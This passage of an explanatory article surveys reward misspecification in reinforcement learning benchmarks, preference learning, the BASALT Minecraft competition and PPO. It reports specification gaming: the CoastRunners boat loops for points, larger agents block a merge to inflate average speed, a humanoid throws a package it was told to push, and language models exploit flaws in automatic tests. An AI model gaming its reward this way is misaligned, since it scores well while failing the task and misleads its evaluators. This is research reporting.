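Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried more obviously wrong rewards. As well as zeros, they used random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rewards with their signs reversed. They tested five algorithms on dozens of datasets. On the Hopper datasets, policies trained on these rewards often did much better than the policies that produced the recordings, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward. The policies trained on wrong rewards also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the three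 rewards included a bonus for staying up.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a property of the algorithms combined with a property of the data. Offline algorithms can't find out what an unrecorded action would lead to, so most are pessimistic and assume the result would be bad. One method subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the value of an action that appears n times in the data. If the constant is 1, an action with 100 recordings loses 0.1 and an action with 4 loses 0.5. Pessimism gives the agent what Li and colleagues call a "survival instinct", a tendency to stay in recorded situations for as long as possible.

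The recordings are usually biased towards good behaviour. In one example, an agent in a small grid world should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings end early if the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever, so the longest recordings are the successful ones. A pessimistic algorithm learned the same policy from all three wrong rewards, and this policy reached the key. An agent that only copied the recorded actions failed.

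In mathematical terms, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

maximise the return under the reward in the data, while staying within the recorded states and actions

If every policy that stays within the data is nearly optimal for the true reward, the reward in the data hardly matters. For example, if the data shows only one route through a building, the agent will take that route under any reward. If it shows routes to ten rooms, the reward determines which room the agent goes to. More varied data can therefore make an agent more sensitive to a wrong reward. Li and colleagues also warn that data can be biased against what the user wants, in which case even the right reward will not produce the right behaviour.

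These algorithms get good results even from wrong rewards because the data limit what the agent can do, so those results don't show that the algorithms work with any reward. If an algorithm learns the same policy from a reward and from its negative, we have no evidence that it could learn to pursue a different goal. Li and colleagues recommend training each algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one. If it scores 90 with the true reward and 85 with a reward that is always zero, the true reward has added only 5 points.

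### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Even when an agent learns from its reward, the reward may not match what people intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

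The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets over and over, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players, without needing to finish the course. A benchmark that used this score would rank it above an agent that won the race.

The programmers designed that score for human players, who mostly want to finish the race and so rarely exploit it this way. The flaw became obvious only when an agent was trained solely to maximise points. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt (2022) built four environments in which the training reward, or proxy, differed from a second reward that stood for the true aim. They then made the agents more capable, for instance with larger networks or longer training. More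 capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

In one of their examples, the agent controls a car that is joining a motorway. The proxy is the average speed of all cars, and the true aim is a short average journey time. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car before it could join, since merging slows down the traffic. For example, if there are 19 other cars and merging slows everyone to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the agent's car stays put and the others continue at 30, the average rises to 19 × 30/20 = 28.5, even though the agent's car never completes its journey.

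Pan and his co-authors showed that an algorithm can become better at maximising a reward while becoming worse at the task. In some cases the true reward fell sharply once the agent passed a certain level of ability, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning. The researchers chose flawed rewards on purpose, so their results do not show how common such flaws are in ordinary benchmarks. Outside simulators, language models also exploit flaws in the automatic tests used to reward them.

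### Checking a driving reward by hand

Designers can find some flaws in a reward function without training an agent. W. Bradley Knox, Alessandro Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed eight sanity checks and applied them to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. In one check, designers compare the returns of a few typical drives. A crash should have a lower return than staying parked, which should have a lower return than a successful trip. In other checks, they look for shaping rewards that change the best policy, loopholes that an agent could exploit, and aspects of good driving that the reward leaves out.

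Another check is to calculate how often the car can crash before driving scores worse than staying parked. Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per metre and −1,000 for a crash, and a parked car gets 0. A car that crashes once per kilometre on average earns 1,000 points and loses 1,000, so it scores the same as a parked car. A car that crashes once every two kilometres scores higher than a parked one. To move the break-even point to one crash per million kilometres, the designer would have to raise the penalty to a billion points.

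Knox and colleagues found flaws in nearly all the reward functions they could check. Most of those they could test on typical drives gave a crash a higher score than staying parked. They estimate that even the most cautious one allowed a crash rate far above that of drunk teenage drivers. These calculations show what the rewards would favour, but they don't measure how the trained agents drove, and an agent may drive better than its reward requires. Still, a designer can do them in minutes, before any training.

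### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write reward functions. In the best-known method, Eureka, a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several candidate rewards as short programs. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each. Eureka keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task, and the language model revises it using statistics from training. This automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues observed in people. It also searches through many more rewards than people do to find one that produces a high benchmark score.

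Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies trained with Eureka's rewards often completed a task without following the instructions. A simulated humanoid was supposed to walk up to a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. Trained with Eureka's reward, it threw the package instead. Their own method, Reward Design Agent (RDA), uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to assess what each policy does. The model divides the instruction into parts, scores the policy on each part and revises the reward accordingly.

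In one round, the humanoid pushed the package with its torso. Because its hands had little contact with the package, the model rewrote the reward for moving the package forward. It multiplied this reward by the contact of the hand that was touching less, so pushing with one hand or none earned none of it. The humanoid had been delivering the package reliably since the early rounds, but its score for following the instruction was only 0.30. Later rounds raised that score to 0.68.

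The table gives average results on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. "Success" is the benchmark's own test of whether the agent reached the goal, and "instructions" is how well it followed them, from 0 to 1:

| Who wrote the reward | ManiSkill: success | ManiSkill: instructions | HumanoidBench: success | HumanoidBench: instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
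| Benchmark designers | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

On the humanoid tasks, Eureka looks slightly better than RDA if success is the only measure, but RDA rates higher for following instructions. GPT-4.1, a vision-language model, gave those ratings, and RDA uses another vision-language model as a judge during training, so its advantage may partly come from the similarity between the two judges.

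### Comparing the methods on equal terms

*RF-Agent*, Eureka and similar methods are hard to compare because their papers used different tasks, language models and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, at the University of Edinburgh and at Anthropic, introduced a common testing system called BIRD. It compared six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks:

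| Method | How it searches for a reward |
|---|---|
| Eureka | Keeps the best reward from each round and revises it |
| REvolve | Keeps several groups of rewards and combines or alters their members |
| RF-Agent | Arranges rewards in a tree so that it can return to earlier ideas |
| R* | Exchanges parts between rewards and refits their weights |
| CARD | Writes one reward per round and can reject it before training |
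| RDA | Has a vision-language model judge images of the behaviour |

The same language model wrote all the rewards without seeing the benchmark's own rewards. Every method except CARD trained 40 policies in each search. REvolve did best overall, though RDA beat it on HumanoidBench. Among the other methods, none consistently beat another by a clear margin. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had reported that its tree search beat earlier methods on 17 control tasks. That advantage did not show up clearly under BIRD's conditions, but BIRD ran RF-Agent for five rounds instead of the published eleven.

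The BIRD researchers then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA or CARD, wherever it applied, across nine tasks. Some choices came from earlier papers and others were their own ideas. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
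- judging each reward by whether its policy succeeded at the task
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its conversation.

Many of the other effects were too uncertain to judge, so this does not prove that the remaining 26 choices are useless. But it suggests that an improvement found with one method and a few tasks often fails to carry over to others. Simple combinations did better. Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four tasks and produced two new methods, ERA-S and ERA-U. These ranked first and second across all 21 tasks, and still did when the researchers excluded the tasks used in development.

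More rounds of revision did not bring the generated rewards closer to the benchmark's own. EPIC distance, which ignores differences due to scale or potential-based shaping, is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, the average EPIC distance from the benchmark's reward was about 0.2 for three of the methods and rose slightly over five rounds. Rewards closer to the benchmark's did not lead to better scores either, with a correlation of only −0.08. Policies can evidently score well on one reward after training on a noticeably different one, as they did in Hungry Thirsty.

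### What the raters saw

To check whether the scores matched what people wanted, two of the BIRD paper's authors rated 257 video clips of trained policies. They judged completion (whether the robot had achieved the task) and, for most clips, naturalness (whether it had done so in the way they expected). They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip.

The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlation is 1 if the two put the clips in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated:

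| Benchmark | Clips | Average score | Average rating | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Gymnasium robots | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

A low correlation between the score and human ratings can mean that the score is wrong or that the raters could not see what mattered. The second explanation fits much of the disagreement on Assistax, where a robot arm helps a disabled person with tasks such as eating or scratching an itch. The ratings were more favourable than the score because the arm often looked well placed and the raters could not tell from the video whether the tool was touching its target.

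But Assistax's training reward had its own flaw. One policy scored well on this reward while scratching an itch, even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did badly on a separate Assistax reward for human preferences.

On HumanoidBench's two tasks, walking and crawling, nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The reward combines posture, forward speed and low effort, and doesn't specify how the legs should move. The researchers also wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the high-scoring policies, so the flaw is in the reward and not only in what reinforcement learning found.

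The result for the nine policies is less striking because the low scorers looked unnatural too, with 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench being the lowest possible. The ratings therefore show that a high score did not ensure normal walking or crawling, but not that pursuing a higher score made the movements stranger. Across all the benchmarks, 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings (15%) had low naturalness ratings.

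Two authors are also a small and unrepresentative panel. On the clips both had rated, they agreed well about completion (rank correlation 0.83) but less well about naturalness (0.54). Few people would mistake hopping backwards for walking, but a larger panel might disagree about subtler cases.

### When a flawed reward is good enough

Researchers who use these benchmarks can reply that they want to compare optimisers, which are meant to maximise whatever reward they receive. By that standard, the CoastRunners agent did very well. It found a strategy that human players had missed and timed it precisely. An algorithm that never found the lagoon would be a worse optimiser.

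This is a good defence if a higher score reflects better optimisation. Hopper mostly meets that condition. In the comparison by Henderson and colleagues, TRPO scored 2,965 on Hopper and DDPG scored 1,632, so TRPO's score was 1.8 times as high. If both robots stayed up for every step, 1,000 points of each score came from the bonus. Without it, the scores are 1,965 and 632, and TRPO's is 3.1 times as high. The bonus makes TRPO's relative lead look smaller, but TRPO ranks first with or without it.

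The defence is weaker for the offline datasets, where an algorithm can score well without using the reward. Researchers comparing optimisers on such data need a control run with a wrong reward, as Li and colleagues recommend.

It also fails when someone uses the ranking to choose an algorithm for a task people care about. The risk depends on how closely the reward matches the intended behaviour. On Meta-World, a higher score usually meant the raters saw a more complete result, so picking the higher-scoring policy would usually be sensible. On HumanoidBench, the score would be a poor guide. According to Pan's results, stronger optimisers can also make a mismatch worse, so a reward that was good enough for earlier algorithms may be inadequate for newer ones.

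A benchmark for methods that learn their goal from people should test whether the method understood those people. A high score is not evidence of this if an agent with a constant reward or only curiosity would score nearly as well. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) cite both the Hopper and the Atari results, and point out that benchmarks designed to challenge reinforcement learning need not suit this purpose. Their competition instead uses tasks in Minecraft, an open world that reveals much less about what the agent is supposed to do.

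## Can methods for learning from people be tested on rewards that researchers already know?

Researchers who develop methods for learning from people still test most of them on simulated robots and Atari games. A benchmark reward is useful for this because it can stand in for the people. The usual test has five steps:

1. The researchers choose an environment with a benchmark reward and hide that reward from the agent.
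2. A program looks at two short clips of the agent's behaviour and prefers the one with more hidden reward. Its answers are simulated feedback.
3. A reward model learns to predict the answers.
4. A standard algorithm trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward.
5. The researchers measure the agent's return under the hidden reward.

If the agent scores nearly as well as one trained directly on the benchmark reward, the method has recovered the goal from comparisons. The test does not show whether the method would work with real people whose goals nobody has written down.

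### Learning from two-second clips

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran this test with both simulated and human feedback in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. While the agent practised, their system repeatedly chose pairs of one- to two-second clips and asked a person which was better. The person could also call them equally good or decline to compare them. The reward model learned from all the answers so far.

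To turn answers into rewards, they assumed that people are more likely to prefer a clip the more reward it contains. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 3 and 2, this gives 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to make the answers people gave as probable as possible.

People also make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. If the totals differ by 10, the formula gives the worse clip a probability of about 0.00005 of being chosen, so a single mistake would greatly distort the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which raises that probability to about 0.05.

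They trained the agent with existing algorithms, A2C for Atari games and TRPO for simulated robots. They kept settings that had worked well on ordinary tasks and adjusted only TRPO's entropy bonus, which encourages exploration, because the predicted reward keeps changing during training. Algorithms developed on benchmark rewards therefore needed hardly any modification to learn from a reward model. But in most of these experiments the reward model was meant to reproduce a benchmark reward, so its predictions probably had a similar structure.

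On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human answers were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. People took three to five seconds per pair, so 700 answers took less than an hour. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as effective as simulated answers to equally effective. With 1,400 simulated answers, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more credit for behaviour that usually leads to success.

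The seven Atari games were harder. Agents trained on simulated feedback came close to the results of ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong, but never on Space Invaders or Breakout. Agents trained on 5,500 human answers usually did about the same as agents trained on as many simulated answers, or slightly worse.

In a few tasks, people's answers differed from the simulated ones in more than accuracy:

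- In Enduro, a racing game, people favoured any progress towards overtaking a car, although the game only rewards overtaking. This shaped the reward, and the agent beat one trained on the game's score.
- With the four-legged Ant robot, people had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright. This also helped more than simulated feedback did.
- In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

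Each human result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, they suggest that simulated feedback gives a fair rough estimate of how many answers a method needs, but is less reliable for predicting which tasks the method will fail on.

Christiano and colleagues also trained three behaviours that had no benchmark reward. Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. A two-legged runner learned to move on one leg, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars. These are better tests of what the method is for, but the researchers gave the feedback themselves and could judge the results only from videos.

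### Why researchers simulate the answers

Suppose a team wants to test a method on eight robot tasks, with five training runs on each and 700 answers per run. At four seconds an answer, people would spend about 31 hours comparing clips. Trying 20 settings would take over 600 hours. A program answers instantly, and other teams can use the same program to repeat the experiment.

A known reward also makes it easier to find out why a method fails. In a realistic task with human feedback, a failure could come from the people, the reward model, the agent or a programming error. DERAIL, a set of diagnostic tasks that Pedro Freire and colleagues published in 2020, uses very simple environments that each test one aspect of an algorithm. Freire's team used it to find design flaws in a popular program for learning from preferences and to test fixes quickly.

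The obvious weakness of simulated feedback is that the simplest program never makes a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues, in *B-Pref*, a benchmark from 2021, dealt with this by adding typical human errors one at a time. It has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with six simulated teachers:

| Teacher | How it compares two clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the one with more hidden reward |
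| Stochastic | Usually prefers the one with more reward, following the formula above |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both contain too little reward |
| Equal | Calls them equally good if their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to what happens near the end |

The myopic teacher gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it, so a reward 20 steps before the end of the clip has about 12% of its normal weight.

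Each agent's score is its true return divided by the return of an agent trained on the true reward. Existing methods did fairly well with the oracle but poorly with more realistic teachers. Earlier studies missed this because they tested only with the oracle. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps none of their simulated teachers behaves exactly like a person, although other researchers can combine the teachers' errors. A simulated teacher can make only the kinds of error that its designers thought of.

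### Using the hidden reward to choose the settings

In these tests, the researchers know the reward that they hide from the agent. If they try 20 learning rates and report the one with the highest true return, they have consulted the hidden reward 20 times, which they couldn't do on a task whose reward nobody knows. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, warned in his *Alignment Newsletter* that such tuning may make methods for learning from people look better than they are. Even the settings that Christiano and colleagues borrowed from ordinary reinforcement learning were ones that other researchers had found using known rewards.

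The best settings may also be different when the data comes from real people. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, by Manu Orsini and colleagues, tested many versions of GAIL and similar methods on simulated robots. According to Shah's summary, the best loss function (the formula that training minimises) was different for demonstrations from humans than for demonstrations from an agent trained on the true reward. Shah wrote the summary without checking the experiments in detail.

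One reason is that people pause to think. In the same situation, a recording may show a person doing nothing at one moment and making the right move at another. A trained agent rarely behaves like this, so a researcher who used simulated demonstrations to choose a loss function could easily pick the wrong one for human demonstrations.

### Do people add up rewards?

Almost all these studies assume that a person compares clips by the total reward in each. If the simulated teacher and the reward model both make this assumption, the test cannot show that it is wrong. Even the simulated teachers in B-Pref modify this assumption rather than replace it.

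Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

Here V is the best return that an agent could still get from a given state. Suppose that the agent is five steps from a goal and receives −1 on every step until it gets there, so V(start) is −5. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it:

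| Clip | Total reward | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Away from the goal | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

A teacher that adds up rewards has no preference between these clips. If the same kind of probability formula uses regret instead, the teacher prefers the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what a person would say.

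Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people in a grid world and found that regret predicted the comparisons better than total reward did. Reward models that assumed people judge by regret also led to policies that suited people better.

They also proved that total reward can be a bad basis for learning even with unlimited answers. One problem arises when episodes can differ in length. If a reward model adds 1 to the reward for every step, two 20-step clips each gain 20 points, so the predicted preference between them stays the same. The answers therefore can't rule out the extra point, even though it can change which policy is best.

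The regret model also has problems. It assumes that viewers can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful if they don't know the task well. It also assumes that they judge decisions and ignore luck, so that they would disapprove of buying a lottery ticket even in a clip where the ticket wins. Finally, calculating regret requires the best possible return under each candidate reward, which practical versions have to approximate. These are good reasons to test preference models on answers from real people, which a simulated teacher cannot provide.

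### Training a second agent on the same reward

In the usual test, the agent and the reward model learn together, and researchers score only the agent. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested whether the finished reward model could train another agent. They trained the reward model on simulated feedback only, froze it, used it to train a new agent from scratch, and measured that agent's return under the true reward.

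On HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, the researchers gave the original agent between 1 million and 8 million steps of practice, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each amount of practice, they trained 50 new agents on the ten resulting reward models. With more practice, the original agent did better, but the new agents did worse.

The choice of clips probably explains this. An agent that practises for longer soon runs well, so most comparisons are between two clips of good running. The reward model then learns little about the clumsy movements that every new agent starts with. Christiano and colleagues had seen a related failure in Pong when they collected answers only at the beginning of training. Their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies.

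McKinney and colleagues also used a small environment with two rooms, in which the agent earned a reward for staying in the inner one. The original agent seldom left that room, so the reward model had few examples from outside it and sometimes predicted very high rewards there. Some new agents went to these places and earned almost no true reward. Averaging the predictions of five reward models reduced the overestimates, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original one. The original agents' scores hardly changed, so the usual test would not have shown that averaging helped.

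This result complicates the argument that a better agent from benchmark research can go straight into a system with a learned reward. If the reward model fits only the agent it was trained with, a replacement may fail even if its algorithm is better. McKinney and colleagues used the same algorithm for both agents on HalfCheetah, so the failure there did not require a change of algorithm. But their tasks were simple, and they warn that averaging may not solve the problem in larger systems.

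The experiment also shows an advantage of simulated feedback. Because McKinney and colleagues knew the reward, they could measure the failure of hundreds of agents without asking anyone to watch them.

### Four Minecraft tasks without a reward

The BASALT competition took the opposite approach. For its four tasks, Shah and colleagues provided no reward function at all, only a description in English and recordings of people doing each task. These are the 2022 versions:

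| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a cave without digging down to it | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Fence in at least two animals of one kind beside a village house, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village, without harming the village | 12 minutes |

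Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's last view before it ends the episode counts as the picture.

Teams could use any method, including writing a reward function by hand, but could not extract extra information from the simulator. The organisers wanted teams to have the same freedom as engineers in the real world, who have no simulator to consult. They checked the leading entries by retraining them, with at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback.

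People watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and said which had done better. TrueSkill, a rating system also used for OpenAI Five, turned these judgements into scores. It estimates each agent's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the skill estimate and a loss lowers it, with a larger change when the result is unexpected.

The organisers then combined the ratings from the four tasks by subtracting each task's average rating and dividing by its standard deviation, or by 1 if the standard deviation was below 1. Without this lower limit, a task on which all agents were about equally bad could decide the competition. For example, if the standard deviation were 0.1, a trivial lead of 0.1 would become a whole point.

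### Who won, and how

In the first year, ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55 for the top three, compared with −0.21 for a simple agent that imitated the recordings. Even the best agents found caves far less reliably than people do, and no team made much progress on building a house.

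The winning team, KAIROS, divided each task into stages. Its agent learned to navigate from the recordings, and a network trained on about 82,000 labelled images recognised things such as caves and water. Hand-written instructions controlled much of the agent's remaining behaviour. The runner-up, Obsidian, only imitated the recordings.

NotYourRL, the third-place team, did train a reward model on comparisons. The team ran out of time to ask people, so a program generated the answers using three rules: a human clip beats an agent's clip, an agent's clip beats a random one, and a later clip beats an earlier one. The reward model predicted these answers with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out of its final entry. High accuracy on simulated answers evidently didn't guarantee that the reward model had learned the task.

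Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, describe the second competition, which attracted 63 teams. This time, teams could start from VPT, a large model that had already learned to play Minecraft from video. The organisers also included two expert players and an agent that acted at random. Some of the average scores were:

| Player | Approach | Score |
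|---|---|---|
| Two people | Experience of the game | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp | Hand-written scripts and trained image detectors | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Finding the most similar recorded situation and copying what the person did | 0.13 |
| voggite | Improved imitation | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Simple imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and a reward model trained on human comparisons | −0.36 |
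| KABasalt | Imitation and a reward model, with VPT | −0.38 |
| Random agent | None | −1.35 |

The two teams that focused on learning a reward from preferences both scored slightly below the baseline. This is weak evidence against the approach, because it was difficult to get it working with VPT in the time available. KABasalt spent much of its effort making incompatible software work together. But five years after the backflip, teams still couldn't take a method that did well with known rewards and expect it to win this competition. The organisers' advisers gave both teams research prizes for attempting what the competition was meant to encourage.

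### Would hand-written rules be enough?

When Shah announced the first competition online, a commenter said that a task such as making a waterfall looked simple enough to program without machine learning, so hand-written methods might win even though they would be useless for more complex tasks. The commenter would have preferred tasks that the designers did not know in advance.

Shah replied that engineers usually know what task they are building a system for, so banning them from using that knowledge would make the test less realistic. The organisers had looked for hand-written solutions to the candidate tasks and dropped a couple of tasks because of them. He predicted that neither hand-written reward functions nor hand-written rules for behaviour would be enough, unless someone spent longer on them than learning from demonstrations would have taken. He was less sure of this for rules than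 for reward functions.

The results partly support each side. GoUp won with the help of scripts for placing pillars, walls and doors. It scored 1.11 on the house task, where the next best team scored 0.04, but people scored about 2.3, so the scripts were not nearly enough to match them. GoUp also trained its detectors on thousands of images it had labelled by hand, so its success does not show what rules could do without learning.

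In a later discussion, another commenter suggested scoring parts of a task automatically, such as whether the agent had found water. Shah objected that any automatic score could also be used as a reward function, and that the competition was supposed to have tasks for which nobody could write one.

### The price of human judgement

Shah and colleagues expected human judging to cost about $100 per submission. At that price, trying 20 settings of one method would cost about $2,000, and judging all 504 submissions to the 2022 competition would have cost about $50,000. They planned to pay judges only at the end and have participants compare one another's agents until then.

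That saved money but gave the teams poor information. The public leaderboard had too few comparisons in 2021, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. Shah and colleagues think this may help explain why only about five teams tried something other than modifying the baseline. Without a reward, it was hard to tell whether a change had improved an agent.

Human verdicts are also noisy. The organisers thought a second round of judging could easily have reordered the top three teams of 2021. In 2022 they recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and required a written reason for every verdict. They discarded 417 answers with poor or irrelevant reasons, about 12% of the total.

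Scores from different years are not comparable. A TrueSkill score depends on the other agents in the competition, so the same agent would score lower against stronger opponents. The judges may also change. Judges called 80% of comparisons a draw in 2021 and between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task. Better agents or different judges could explain the difference. By contrast, a return of 3,000 on a fixed version of Hopper represents the same performance every year.

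*BEDD*, a 2023 dataset by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, is meant to make human judgements reusable. It contains 26 million image-action pairs from people doing the four tasks, for training agents. It also contains the 2022 competition's 3,049 comparisons, which took 65 people 273 hours, or more than five minutes per comparison. Researchers can have judges compare a new agent's videos with the stored ones, without repeating the comparisons among the 17 agents and people already in the dataset.

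The judges also answered other questions, which revealed differences that a single score would hide. GoUp's agent made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players' rate, but it was worse at choosing where to put them and at taking a good picture. A program that only checked for a waterfall would not have detected these weaknesses.

BEDD also includes a task with an ordinary reward function, obtaining a diamond shovel, so that researchers can try out ideas quickly. The original competition proposal also suggested testing methods with simulated comparisons from another Minecraft task. So even the organisers of BASALT saw known rewards as useful during development. Milani and colleagues insist only that the final evaluation use human judges.

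### Judging agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent robot studies that lack a suitable score, such as Meta Motivo and BIRD, still rely on people, usually only a few, to watch the robots. RoboArena, which a group of universities started in 2025, ranks policies on real robot arms by comparing them in pairs. An evaluator chooses a task, runs two policies without knowing which is which, and says which did better. There is no fixed list of tasks for developers to tune for, but each comparison takes a person and a robot.

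Other researchers, including RDA's creators, have replaced the human judge with a vision-language model. A model can judge thousands of videos at little cost, and if its version and settings stay fixed, its ratings vary much less than those of a changing group of people. But Shah's objection to automatic scores applies here too. Once a program can judge the task, developers can train agents to score highly on its ratings, and people still have to check whether a highly rated agent did what they wanted.

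## Did algorithms built on games and simulated robots carry over to training language models on human preferences?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. By 2022, OpenAI was using it to train language models on human preferences. This is close to a natural experiment on whether an algorithm developed on benchmark rewards also works on a reward based on what people want, except that the task changed along with the reward. A simulated robot starts by moving at random, whereas a language model can already write fluent text before reinforcement learning begins.

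### How PPO works

PPO is a policy gradient method, meaning it adjusts the policy directly instead of looking up the best action in a table of values, as Q-learning does. The agent tries some actions, and training makes those that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely. The advantage, A, is the return that followed an action minus the expected return, which a second network, called the critic, estimates.

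The basic method changes the policy network's weights in the direction

average of A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. After one update, the agent discards its data and collects more. Using the same data for several updates would require less data, but *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that this often led to destructively large changes in the policy.

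PPO limits those changes. It calculates the ratio q = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s), where π_old is the policy that collected the data, and maximises

average of min[q·A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A]

The clip function replaces any q above 1 + ε with 1 + ε, and any q below 1 − ε with 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, an action brings no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. The minimum matters when the policy has moved in the wrong direction, as some examples show:

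| A | q | q·A | Clipped version | Objective | What training does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Stops making the good action more likely |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | Makes the good action more likely again |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.6 | −1.6 | Stops making the bad action less likely |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3 | −2.4 | −3 | Makes the bad action less likely again |

PPO can therefore always correct a mistake, but it has no reason to overdo an improvement.

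Schulman and colleagues chose this objective by comparing several versions on seven simulated robot tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah. They scaled the scores on each task so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39 because it did much worse than random on HalfCheetah.

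Whether PPO or a more complicated method called ACER did better on 49 Atari games depended on the measure of success. PPO had the highest average score over all of training in 30 games, and ACER in 18. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER had the highest average in 28 games, and PPO in 19. PPO learned faster but often finished with a lower score. It appealed partly because adding it to an existing program took only a few lines of code.

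### From robots to summaries

Christiano's team used TRPO and A2C, which are related to PPO, to train agents on human comparisons, but only in simulators and games. Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied PPO to the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The state is the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). They used an existing implementation of PPO, chose the batch size, learning rate and a few other settings, and left the rest at their defaults.

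They made one important addition, to the reward. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, the policy π received

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

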